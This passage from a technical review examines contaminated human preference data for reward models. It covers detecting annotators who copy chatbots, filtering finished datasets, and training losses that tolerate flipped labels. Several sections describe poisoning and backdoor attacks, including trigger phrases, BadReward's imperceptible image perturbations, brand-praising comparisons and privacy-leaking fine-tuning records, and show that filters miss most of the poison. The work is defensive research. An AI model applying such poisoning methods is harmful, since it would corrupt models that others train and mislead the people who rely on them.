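where $Z$ is the model's answer, $k$ is A or B, $x_{i,q}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gave to comparison $q$, and $q'$ is a different comparison on which the model gave the same answer.

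Suppose honest annotators choose A in 60% of the comparisons where the model chose A. Two of them would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Because they have read the same responses, they agree on 70%, so each scores 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18. An annotator who copies the model chooses A every time. An honest annotator agrees with the copier 60% of the time, whether they are judging the same comparison or different ones, so the copier scores 0. Two copiers always agree, even on different comparisons, so they also score 0 against each other. Someone clicking at random scores 0 too.

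When a scale has more than two options, the method first finds which pairs of labels occur together in the data more often than by chance, and counts those pairs as agreement.

The researchers tested this on 10,461 preference questions with real labels from people recruited on Prolific, two ordinary labellers and two experts for each question. Nobody knew which of them had cheated, if any, so the researchers replaced some with simulated cheats. Up to 20% of the labellers submitted GPT-4's answers, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the dataset's most common label nine times out of ten. The researchers compared methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen cheat as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest labeller, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

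| Method | Average AUROC | AUROC that nine runs in ten exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Agreement corrected for chance | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Agreement only where the annotators differ from the model | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Agreement within the model's piles, corrected for chance | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The last column matters to a developer who doesn't know what mixture of cheats to expect. In a bad run, each of the older methods ranked honest people as more suspicious than cheats, while the new one still worked reasonably well. The advantage was much smaller on three sets of labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, where chance-corrected agreement scored 0.84 to 0.92 and the new method 0.85 to 0.94. Dawid–Skene often did better when all the cheats were careless and none used a language model. The requester may not need the model to label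 every question, since labeling half was enough to beat chance-corrected agreement in nearly all the tests.

The tests used GPT-4 for both the copiers' answers and the requester's, which made the problem easier, because the method works well only if the requester queries the model the copiers used. When the researchers compared labels from two different models, sorting by one model's answers often left a good deal of agreement between the other model and the human labellers. If the requester's model gave answers unrelated to those of the copiers' model, the sorting would change nothing, and in the example above the copiers would again outscore honest people once they made up more than a fifth of the workforce. Real models share many preferences, so a mismatch should usually weaken the method less than this. But a requester can't know which chatbots its annotators use, and they may not all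 use the same one.

The simulated copiers also copied every answer. A real annotator might use a chatbot's answers only for the long comparisons. The theory predicts that this annotator would score somewhere between an honest annotator and a full copier, which is harder to spot. The theory doesn't cover someone who reads the responses, forms an opinion and then combines it with the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues think that catching such people may require checking many answers against known correct ones, which preference data don't have.

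Some of the original labellers scored below the average simulated cheat. The researchers suggest that these people may already have been cheating or may have received unusually difficult questions. A developer would have to decide what to do about them without being able to tell from the data which explanation is right.

### Comparing the labels with the texts

J-Detector, from Li and colleagues, uses only an annotator's labels and the texts the annotator judged, so it doesn't need several annotators to label the same comparison. It measures each text's length, vocabulary, tone and other features that sway machine judges, and a small language model adds scores for style, wording and format. A standard classifier then learns how human and machine labels each relate to these features, using judgments whose source is known. To judge a group of labels from one source, the detector adds up the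 evidence from each label.

The researchers measured the detector's performance mainly by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged labels that are machine-made with the share of machine-made labels that the detector flags. Methods in the study that were essentially guessing scored about 50. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of responses, the best version of the detector reached 74 with four labels per group. In separate tests on the same dataset, F1 rose from 64 with one label per group to 85 with 16. The labels used a graded scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. When the researchers reduced this scale to little more than a choice between the two responses, F1 fell from 73 to 58.

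A basic preference record holds only a choice, so 58 is a better guide to that kind of data than 74. Detection was almost perfect on HelpSteer2, where annotators give each response several scores, because people and models combine the scores differently. Developers could therefore make copying easier to detect by asking for graded ratings of several qualities. The extra questions would take honest annotators longer and give dishonest ones another reason to use a chatbot.

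Commercial models such as GPT-5-mini were generally harder to detect than open ones, and larger models were harder to detect than smaller ones from the same family. Overall, models with higher Arena scores were also harder to detect. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the closer a model's judgments are to people's, the harder the two are to tell apart. This is somewhat reassuring, since a label that a person would also have given does the reward model little harm. But it also suggests that detection will get harder as chatbots improve.

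The detector also did worse when judgments came from a mix of models. On HelpSteer2, its F1 dropped from 99.8 to 66.9 as the researchers combined judgments from up to ten models. Annotators on a real project would probably use several chatbots too. The detector also needs machine judgments to learn from, so the developer must guess which models to collect them from, a problem similar to the one Zhang and colleagues have.

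### Who gets flagged

Suppose a project has 1,000 annotators, of whom 100 copy a chatbot. A detector that catches 80% of the copiers and wrongly flags 20% of the honest annotators would flag 80 copiers and 180 honest people, so more than two-thirds of those flagged would be honest. The best method in the table above, with an AUROC of 0.85, would probably do slightly worse. If the scores of honest and dishonest annotators followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 73% of the copiers while flagging 20% of the honest annotators.

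How far a developer can trust a flag depends on how common copying is, even though the detector stays the same:

| Copiers per 1,000 annotators | Copiers flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are right | Copiers among those who remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% | 3% |
| 300 | 240 | 140 | 63% | 10% |
| 840 | 672 | 32 | 95% | 57% |

The last row uses the share of MTurk workers whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using a model in their survey about drones. At that rate, nearly every flag would be right, but most of the annotators left after screening would still be copiers. In the first row, screening cleans the data well, but most of the annotators it flags are honest.

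A developer who only wants better data might accept the first row. Discarding the labels of all 260 people cuts the copiers' share from 10% to about 3% and wastes a fifth of the honest labels, but only the developer loses money if it still pays for them. If it refused to pay, and each annotator had labelled 180 comparisons at 50 cents each, 180 people who had done the work would lose $90 each, or $16,200 in total. Rejected work can also keep people from getting future jobs. Under an entry rule like Xu and Malkin's, someone with 100 approved jobs would be shut out at the third rejection. Some researchers already withhold payment when they suspect that an annotator used a chatbot, and Velutharambath and colleagues question the ethics of doing so on unreliable signals.

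A flag is more useful as a reason to check an annotator again. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, requiring people to fail both before being flagged would flag 64 copiers and 36 honest people. Independence is hard to get because the Arena test for suspicious voters, agreement scores and J-Detector all treat unusual judgments as a warning sign in some way, so someone with unusual opinions could fail more than one.

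The honest annotators whom these tests wrongly flag are therefore not a random sample. In the worked example, someone who reads every response carefully but consistently prefers the opposite of what most people prefer would agree with an honest colleague on 30% of comparisons, against 48% expected by chance. This person would score −0.18, which is worse than the copier's 0. J-Detector could make a similar mistake with someone who honestly likes long, elaborate answers, though the researchers did not test for that.

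Removing such people changes what the reward model learns. Suppose 720 of the 900 honest annotators prefer short answers and 180 prefer long ones, and the detector wrongly flags 15% of the first group and 40% of the second. That is 180 false alarms, as before, but it leaves 612 who prefer short answers and 108 who prefer long ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest labels alone would put the short answer 1.39 ahead in reward. If the chatbot also prefers short answers, the gap is 1.52 without screening and 1.77 with it, so screening moves the gap further from 1.39 than the copiers did. If the chatbot prefers long answers, the gap is 0.94 without screening and 1.56 with it, which is much closer to 1.39.

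Pew's results show how hard it is to tell whom a filter has removed. Its trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than white respondents, and were also especially likely to flag people who gave their age as 18 to 29. Mercer explains that insincere respondents tend to say they belong to these groups, probably falsely in many cases. If so, many of the people the filter removed were impostors, whose answers would have misrepresented the groups. But a developer recruiting annotators from hard-to-reach groups would see the same high rate of flags whether the filter was removing impostors or real members whose views differ from the majority's.

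## Can filtering find the bad comparisons in a finished dataset?

A developer who downloads a finished dataset usually has only the prompts, responses and labels, so any filter has to work from those. Such filters can remove many false labels, and training on carefully filtered data has produced better reward models. But they also remove honest minority opinions, and when researchers planted poisoned comparisons that looked like ordinary data, even their best filter missed most of them.

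### Checking labels against a trusted reward model

The simplest filter uses a reward model that the developer trusts to find labels with a high training loss. The loss on a comparison is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, so a loss above 0.69 means that the model scores the other response higher.

The result of a loss test depends on which data trained the model. In the medicine example, where an attacker reversed 400 cautious labels, testing loss with a model trained on the same data would have made the attack stronger. A model trained on clean data from elsewhere would still give the cautious answer an 80% chance of winning, so each incautious label would have a loss of 1.61 and each cautious one a loss of 0.22. Discarding the high-loss labels would remove all 400 reversed ones.

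It would also remove the 200 incautious labels that honest annotators had given. The remaining data would then show unanimous agreement on a question where a fifth of people disagreed. When errors are rare, a larger share of the removed labels are honest. If carelessness had reversed 5% of the labels on an 80–20 question, only 17% of the labels against the majority would be false, compared with half if it had reversed 20%.

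*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes fDPO, a method that checks the preferred response instead of the label. The developer first trains a reward model. During DPO, the language model writes its own response to each prompt, and the developer drops the comparison if the reward model scores the preferred response lower than the language model's. The paper argues that a poor response labelled as preferred does more harm than a good one labelled as rejected. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so making a poor response more likely takes probability away from better ones.

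This check suits careless labels, since a mistaken click often leaves the worse response marked as preferred. It would be less effective at catching a reversed label between two good responses, or a good answer that also advertises a brand, because the preferred response in either case could score higher than the model's own attempt. A reward model trained on the same contaminated comparisons would also have learned some of their mistakes.

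### Keeping 26 million comparisons out of 40 million

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes what is probably the largest public use of a reward-model filter. The researchers gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and trained on 26 million of them. They began with about a million, some labelled by people and the rest by language models given similar human-verified examples. Over eight rounds they trained a reward model on the machine labels, tested it on the human labels, and collected more comparisons like those it got wrong.

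They then applied two filters to the remaining tens of millions of comparisons:

- If the reward model gave the recorded label a probability above 0.5, they kept the comparison without further checks. Otherwise a group of language models made the final judgment.
- They trained a second reward model on human-verified labels alone. A comparison passed if its original label agreed with this model and also with either the language models or the first reward model. About 5 million passed this way.

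In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve on the initial reward model, whereas adding filtered ones improved it steadily. The final reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The filtered dataset was also very large, so that gap reflects both quality and quantity, though quantity alone did little in the unfiltered run.

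The researchers also reversed labels among the discarded comparisons and added those comparisons back, which raised the average to 88.6%. This suggests many of the discarded labels were wrong. Part of the gain might come from training the new model to agree more strongly with the filter's preferences. But the score also rose from 83.4% to 87.2% on a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, which is harder to explain that way.

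Reversing an honest minority label is worse than deleting it, because the annotator is then counted as agreeing with the majority. In the medicine example, the attacked topic would end up with 1,000 labels for the cautious answer and none against. Most reward-model benchmarks would not reveal the loss of minority opinion, since they count one response to each question as correct.

The 14 million discarded comparisons don't estimate how much human feedback is contaminated, because the researchers put every comparison that people had originally labelled into the first stage. The large automatic filters ran on the rest, much of which language models had openly labelled.

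The trusted reward model also took human effort to build. When the researchers tested the parts of their method separately, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, and human filtering raised it by 2.3. The gain from human filtering depended on the information and tools annotators had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved a reward model from 71.0% to 71.4%. Giving them notes on what a good answer needed brought it to 72.1%, and a written procedure with search engines and chatbots as aids brought it to 74.2%. The rules forbade annotators to rely entirely on a chatbot, but a developer who adopts this method still has to check whether they comply.

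### Does a second model help?

Requiring several models to agree should protect against the mistakes of any one of them, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and each of two reward models picks the better response 80% of the time. If the developer keeps only labels that both models agree with, and the models make mistakes independently, 64% of the right labels and 4% of the wrong ones survive, so 1.5% of the remaining labels are wrong. If the two models make exactly the same mistakes, 5.9% are wrong, the same as when filtering with one model.

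Public reward models are probably closer to the second case. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the 20 best open models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, were either built from the same base model or trained on very similar data. The first reward model in that project was also trained on labels from language models, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with the model trained only on human-verified labels.

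Disagreement between models is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the label is wrong, that the two responses are about equally good, or that people want different things. A developer who drops every comparison on which the models disagree will keep only the easy ones.

### Influence on a small trusted set

A developer who has a few hundred carefully checked labels can ask whether each comparison in the larger dataset makes the reward model better or worse at predicting them. Retraining the model without each comparison in turn would answer the question but would take far too long. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the answer from a single trained model:

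$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on comparison $i$, $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the average loss on the trusted labels, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which helps determine how far the model's parameters move when a comparison's weight changes. If $I_i$ is positive, giving comparison $i$ more weight would increase the loss on the trusted labels, so the comparison is suspect.

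A simple example is a reward model that scores responses only by length and whose weight on length is still zero. In every pair, one response is 100 words longer than the other, and the trusted labels always favour the shorter one. If length is measured in hundreds of words, a training label that favours the longer response has an influence of +1, and one that favours the shorter has an influence of −1. The filter would remove the labels that favour the longer response.

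*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions detected complex labeller biases in preference datasets and could help non-expert labellers judge more like experts. The method might also detect a bias towards long answers, whether it comes from a chatbot or from tired annotators, because such a bias affects many comparisons and a modest trusted set can reveal it.

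The method is less promising against a trigger phrase. The trusted set almost certainly doesn't contain the phrase, so a poisoned comparison that changes the model's behaviour only when the phrase appears would have an influence close to zero. The method also reflects the preferences of whoever labelled the trusted set. If the experts all prefer short answers, an honest label favouring a long answer looks as harmful as a careless label.

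### Looking inside the reward model

Other filters use a reward model's internal activity instead of its final score. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as content that promotes discrimination.

Shi and colleagues, whose SAFER method also served as an attack, used such features to remove suspicious safety comparisons. They trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons and extracted 16,384 features from each. They looked for features that differed most between preferred and rejected responses, had GPT-4o rate how relevant these were to safety, and kept the 32 with the highest rating. Each comparison then received the score

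$$s = \frac{\Phi(h^{w})}{n^{w}} - \frac{\Phi(h^{l})}{n^{l}}$$

where $h^{w}$ and $h^{l}$ are the feature activities for the preferred and rejected responses, $n^{w}$ and $n^{l}$ are their lengths, and $\Phi$ adds up the features linked to safe behaviour and subtracts those linked to unsafe behaviour. A low score means that the preferred response looks less safe than the rejected one. Shi and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the lowest scores, retrained, and measured accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench.

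| Comparisons removed | Chosen by | 1-billion model | 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 4% | Chance | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| 4% | Reward model's own scores | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| 4% | SAFER | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| 10% | Chance | 91.2 | 94.1 |
| 10% | Reward model's own scores | 92.2 | 94.3 |
| 10% | SAFER | 93.4 | 95.8 |

Removing comparisons at random changed the score by as much as a point, so SAFER's gains of nearly two points are real but modest. Using the reward model's own scores to choose which comparisons to remove did hardly better than removing them at random, as one might expect from a model trained on the suspect labels. SAFER worked best when it removed 4% of the comparisons. The researchers suggest that removing more also discards rare borderline cases that help the reward model generalise. Their tables give two different figures for SAFER at 8%, so small differences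 in score between removal rates mean little.

The researchers did not plant any errors in this test, so it doesn't show how many of the discarded labels were false. Their attack hints at how the filter might perform against poisoning. Reversing the 0.5% of labels with the highest scores lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 83.1%, while reversing 0.5% at random did no harm. Reversing a label swaps the two terms in the formula, which changes the sign of the score and would move these comparisons from the top of the list to near the bottom. Removing the lowest 4% should therefore catch most of them, provided the poisoning had not changed the features much, but an attacker who expected this filter would choose other comparisons.

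*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for triggers. It examines small changes to a prompt or response that reverse a reward model's preference without changing the meaning. One of its four reward models was the 7-billion-parameter model that Rando and Tramèr had deliberately poisoned, in a version with 10% poisoned training data. For pairs from HH-RLHF, the researchers trained a small classifier on the difference between the model's internal activity on the two responses, to tell pairs with the trigger from pairs without it.

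A classifier that used the raw activity reached an AUROC of 0.61, not much better than guessing, while one that used sparse features reached 0.98. Suppressing the features that the trigger activated also restored the correct preference in 95% of the pairs that the reward model had judged correctly until the trigger was added. With those features suppressed, the model still judged 96% of the untriggered pairs correctly. The same features identified the individual words responsible, which would help a person inspect a suspicious prompt.

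These figures measure how well the classifier flags triggered prompts given to a finished reward model, not how well it would clean a dataset. The classifier learned from examples that contained the trigger, and a developer with a suspicious file has no such examples. The raw activity did much better on the study's other dataset, a set of factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.96, so the advantage of sparse features depends on the data.

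### Using disagreement among annotators

Dataset builders often have several labels for the same comparison, which later users don't have. NVIDIA used these labels to filter each item in its HelpSteer datasets.

For *HelpSteer2* (2024), up to five annotators rated each response, and NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most. The labelling firm had at least two people review each annotation and removed the work of annotators it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others, so part of the screening relied on knowing who made each annotation. The firm and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations, but that share doesn't measure contamination, because keeping three ratings out of five discards 40% even if every annotator is honest.

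The successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), had three to five annotators choose directly between the responses in each pair. They used a six-step scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no neutral step. Annotators could also say that neither response was valid, and a single such vote removed the pair. For each remaining pair, the researchers kept the three votes closest to one another and discarded the pair if these differed by more than two steps. They averaged the three votes and left pairs whose average rounded to zero out of reward-model training. The published dataset has 40,476 pairs.

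Adding annotators makes this rule weaker. With five votes and no neutral step, at least three must be on the same side, and those three can't differ by more than two steps. Every pair with five valid votes therefore passes, even if all five people clicked at random. With four people clicking at random, about 67% of pairs would pass, and with three, about 28%.

Agreement among the remaining votes is also a poor sign of quality. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If every annotator had clicked at random on the six steps, the same selection rule would produce a kappa between about 0.83 and 0.89, depending on how many people judged each pair. HelpSteer3's annotators did much better than random clicking, since reward models trained on parts of the dataset reached 82.4% on the RM-Bench benchmark and 73.7%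 on JudgeBench, against 77.3% and 68.6% for the same base model trained on the best earlier dataset. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, annotators and size, so this comparison doesn't show what the filter contributed.

The rule can also erase a real division of opinion. If five people vote −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, the rule keeps 2, 2 and 3 and records the second response as better, although two of the five clearly preferred the first. The researchers say that large disagreement suggests an overly subjective question or annotators who missed something important, which is sometimes true.

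Disagreement is common before this kind of selection. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets made up mainly of real users' requests. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 in one, where four people judged each pair, and 0.389 for preferences derived from the individual ratings in the other, HelpSteer2. A filter that treated all of this disagreement as error would discard a lot of honest opinion.

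The filter would also keep any bias that most annotators share. The HelpSteer3 reward model trained on the English data chose the right response about 85% of the time when both responses were short, but only 60% when the wrong one was longer. For the model trained on the multilingual data, accuracy fell only from 85% to 78%. Different firms supplied the two groups of annotators and the prompts came from different places, so the cause isn't clear. If the English annotators, or chatbots that some of them had consulted against the rules, tended to favour longer responses, their votes would match and pass the filter.

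### Poison that looks like ordinary data

All of these filters rely on a bad comparison standing out in some way. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes BadReward, an attack whose bad comparisons are designed not to stand out. It targets image generators trained on comparisons between pictures, and the attacker never changes the labels.

The attacker submits two pictures for a prompt, such as one about fruit. One looks like a good picture of fruit, but changes too small to notice make the reward model's image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers, encode it as if it showed strawberries. The other is plainly worse. Honest annotators choose the better-looking picture, so the reward model learns to favour strawberries whenever the prompt mentions fruit. With 2% of the data poisoned, one image generator drew strawberries for 90% to 97% of such prompts, depending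 on the training method, up from 6%.

Having other people relabel the pairs would not help, since honest people would give the same labels. In a small blind test, annotators preferred the poisoned picture in 92% of 120 pairs and flagged fewer than 1% of the poisoned pictures as odd.

The researchers tried six statistical detectors. Two measured how far a record lay from typical data (Mahalanobis distance), and two measured how easily a record could be separated from the rest (Isolation Forest). The last two used a reward model trained on clean data and flagged pairs in which the preferred picture scored low or won by a small margin.

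| Detector | AUROC | Poison caught at 1% false alarms | Poison caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, preferred picture | 0.81 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Distance, difference between pictures | 0.53 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation Forest, preferred picture | 0.42 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Isolation Forest, difference between pictures | 0.39 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Low reward for preferred picture | 0.66 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
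| Small reward margin | 0.67 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The last row shows why an AUROC above 0.5 can mislead. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would discard most of the dataset. At a threshold a developer might accept, the margin detector caught slightly less poison than random flagging would have.

Even the best detector would have done little to stop the attack. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with 200 poisoned, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would remove about 48 poisoned comparisons and 490 clean ones, leaving about 1.6% of the remaining data poisoned. In an earlier test with the fruit prompts, where the researchers set the labels themselves, the reward model's bias towards strawberries was strongest at a poisoning rate of 1.5%. Duan and colleagues also suspect that the best detector worked partly by recognising which program had drawn the pictures, an accident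 of their setup that a real attacker could avoid.

BadReward assumes that the attacker knows which image encoder the reward model uses, and changes to a sentence are easier to see than changes to pixels. The closest equivalent to its attack in text is the comparison from *Best-of-Venom*, in which a good answer that praises a brand beats a worse one. As described earlier, Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that anomaly detectors missed most of the triggers they had planted in text comparisons.

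Text filters did little better on a related kind of data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied a malicious contributor to a set of example questions and answers that a model learns to imitate, rather than to preference data. The poison, 100 of 5,140 records in the default setup, made the trained model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. The best of several filters, a text anomaly detector called CVDD, had an F1 of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. A filter that caught 38 of the 100 poisoned records and wrongly flagged about 62 clean ones would have that score, and most of the poison would still reach the model. Flagging every record would score about 0.04, so the detector did find a real signal.

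A stricter threshold on a trusted reward model doesn't solve this problem. If the model gives the brand-praising answer a 90% chance of winning, the poisoned label has a loss of 0.11. On a question that splits honest annotators 80–20, the minority labels have a loss of 1.61 and the majority labels 0.22. A threshold low enough to remove the poisoned label would therefore also remove every label on the 80–20 question.

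## Can training tolerate the contamination that screening misses?

Changing the training method can undo much of the harm from scattered errors, but it offers little protection when false labels concentrate on one subject. Some methods rely on the majority of labels being correct, and these can make a targeted attack slightly worse because the false labels are part of the majority on the attacked subject. Most tests so far have used labels that researchers flipped at random.

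### A loss that cancels random flips

If a developer knows that random errors have flipped a share $\eta$ of the labels, they can change the loss so that the errors cancel out. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed this loss for each comparison:

$$\hat{\ell}(y) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(y) - \eta\,\ell(\bar{y})}{1-2\eta}$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the ordinary loss on the recorded label and $\ell(\bar{y})$ is the loss if the label were reversed. Write $a$ for the ordinary loss on the true label and $b$ for the loss on its reverse. The dataset contains the true label with probability $1-\eta$ and the reversed one with probability $\eta$, so the average corrected loss is

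$$\frac{(1-\eta)\big[(1-\eta)a-\eta b\big]+\eta\big[(1-\eta)b-\eta a\big]}{1-2\eta}=\frac{\big[(1-\eta)^2-\eta^2\big]\,a}{1-2\eta}=a$$

The terms in $b$ cancel, and $(1-\eta)^2-\eta^2$ equals $1-2\eta$. On average, the model trains as if every label were true.

In the rice example, true labels push with strength 0.31 and false ones push the opposite way with strength 0.69, so a flip rate of 20% leaves an average push of only 0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.11. The corrected loss adds $\eta/(1-2\eta)$, or 0.33, to every push, so true labels push with strength 0.64 and false ones with 1.02. The average is then 0.8 × 0.64 − 0.2 × 1.02 = 0.31, the same as with clean labels. The correction makes each false label more harmful, but the true labels also push harder, and there are enough of them to make up for it.

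Chowdhury and colleagues show that the method needs roughly $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many with 20% of the labels flipped and 25 times as many with 40% flipped.

They tested it by training a small language model, GPT-2 large, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. A separate sentiment model scored the results from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected version 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Correcting the loss of a separate reward model also raised the score, from 0.78 to 0.94. The task was easy, though, since sentiment was the only criterion and they kept only pairs with a clear difference between the reviews.

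### When the rate is wrong or the flips have a target

The corrected loss turns a recorded share $q$ into an estimate of the true share, $(q-\eta)/(1-2\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the assumed flip rate. Suppose 80% of people prefer the shorter of two answers and carelessness has flipped 10% of the labels, so 74% of the recorded labels favour it. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 20% would train the model towards a share of 90% and a score gap of 2.20, when the correct gap is 1.39. Assuming 30% gives an impossible share of 110%, and the loss then falls without limit as the score gap grows.

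Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-back data. But held-back labels from the same collection contain the same errors, so a developer would need some labels known to be clean.

The correction fails against targeted flips even when the developer knows the error rate. In the medicine example, the attacker reversed 0.4% of the dataset and cut the cautious share on one topic from 80% to 40%. Correcting for a rate of 0.4% changes that share to 39.9%. If the developer knew that 40% of the labels on this topic were false and corrected for that rate, the estimate would be 0%, even further from the original 80%. The formula assumes that errors go in both directions, but the attacker reversed only cautious labels. Machine-made labels break the same assumption if the chatbots all make the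 same mistake.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate differ from one comparison to another. Its loss, FA-DPO, uses features of each comparison to estimate the chance that it is mislabeled. This could help if, for instance, annotators make more mistakes on long responses. But the developer has to guess which features predict errors, and an attacker can flip labels on comparisons that those features don't single out.

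### Treating some comparisons as outliers

A developer who doesn't know the flip rate can let the model treat a few comparisons as exceptions. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add an adjustment $\delta_i$ to each comparison in the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_i^{w} \succ y_i^{l}) = \sigma\big(r(y_i^{w}) - r(y_i^{l}) + \delta_i\big)$$

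A positive $\delta_i$ can explain why a label contradicts the scores, so the scores themselves don't have to change as much. To stop the model from explaining away everything, training adds a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$ to the loss, which keeps most adjustments at exactly zero. The best adjustment has a simple formula:

$$\delta_i = \max\big\{\ln(1/\lambda - 1) - \big[r(y_i^{w}) - r(y_i^{l})\big],\; 0\big\}$$

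With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the adjustment is zero for every label that agrees with the model. It is 0.8 for the false rice label, because the model scores the answer marked as better 0.8 lower than the other answer. This reduces the strength of the label's push on the scores from 0.69 to 0.5. In general, the method limits every label's push to $\lambda$ without discarding any comparison.

Bukharin and colleagues first tested the outlier approach on three simulated robots with three kinds of label error: more noise on close calls, a bias towards recent events, and wrong labels on the clearest pairs. It did better than ordinary training in nearly every setting, often by a lot. With moderate noise on close calls, the Hopper robot reached 65% of the performance that the true reward would have produced, compared with 41% under ordinary training. Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs most resembles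 an attack, and neither method worked well when 25% of labels were reversed in this way. Ordinary training reached 8% to 21% of full performance and the outlier approach 16% to 26%.

They also trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on two public datasets without adding errors, and had Claude 3 compare its responses with those of the model before preference training. The outlier version of DPO won 64.1% of comparisons on dialogue, against 59.9% for ordinary DPO, and 62.1% on summaries, against 57.7%. These gaps of about four points are only modest evidence, since each task had 800 test prompts. Filtering the data and training again did slightly better than the outlier version on summaries (62.6%) but worse on dialogue (55.1%), and took twice the computation.

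The method adjusted 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons, which Bukharin and colleagues take as a sign that the summary data contain more errors. But the dialogue data were HH-RLHF, and *Aligning to Illusions* estimated that 10–15% of the labels in that dataset were wrong. The share of adjusted comparisons is a poor measure of contamination because it depends on the penalty and the model's confidence.

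The method also reduces the influence of honest minorities. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, an 80–20 split among honest annotators produces a score gap of 1.95, as if 87.5% of them had agreed. On the attacked medicine topic, where 60% of the labels now favour the reckless answer, the method would treat the remaining cautious labels as outliers and raise the reckless answer's lead from 0.41 to 0.69.

### Can a model tell a false label from an unpopular one?

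*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) calculates how well any method could identify a flipped label from a single annotation. If half of all labels are flipped, even a method that knows the true score gap $d$ has an error rate of at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. On a question that splits honest people 80–20, this is 20%, because a fifth of them would give the label that looks wrong. Identifying every flip in 100,000 comparisons would require gaps of about 11.5 or more, where fewer than one person in 100,000 would disagree.

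Their own method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1, training uses the label as given; at ½ it ignores the label, and at 0 it reverses it. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model's predictions strongly contradict the label. They tested RW-DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The rivals included PLC-DPO, which estimates whether each label is right, reversed or a tie and mixes the corresponding losses. The table shows how often, in percent, a reward model preferred each trained model's answers to those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, so 50 means the two were preferred equally often.

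| Training method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Corrected loss, given the true rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Label smoothing, given the true rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The corrected loss recovered only part of the damage, even with the right rate. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports a similar result for random flips in a safety dataset, where the corrected loss slowed the decline but performance still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates. Label smoothing, which adds a share of the reversed label's loss instead of subtracting it, did worse than ordinary DPO here but helped in the CompassDPO tests.

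Random flips seem to barely affect PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, but probably not because these methods find the false labels. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the unflipped ones. PLC-DPO corrected flipped labels no more often than chance would predict, yet it performed as well as RW-DPO. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers had flipped no labels. This may be because UltraFeedback contains errors of its own, but it is also plausible that both methods make the trained model less confident in general, which helps with or without contamination.

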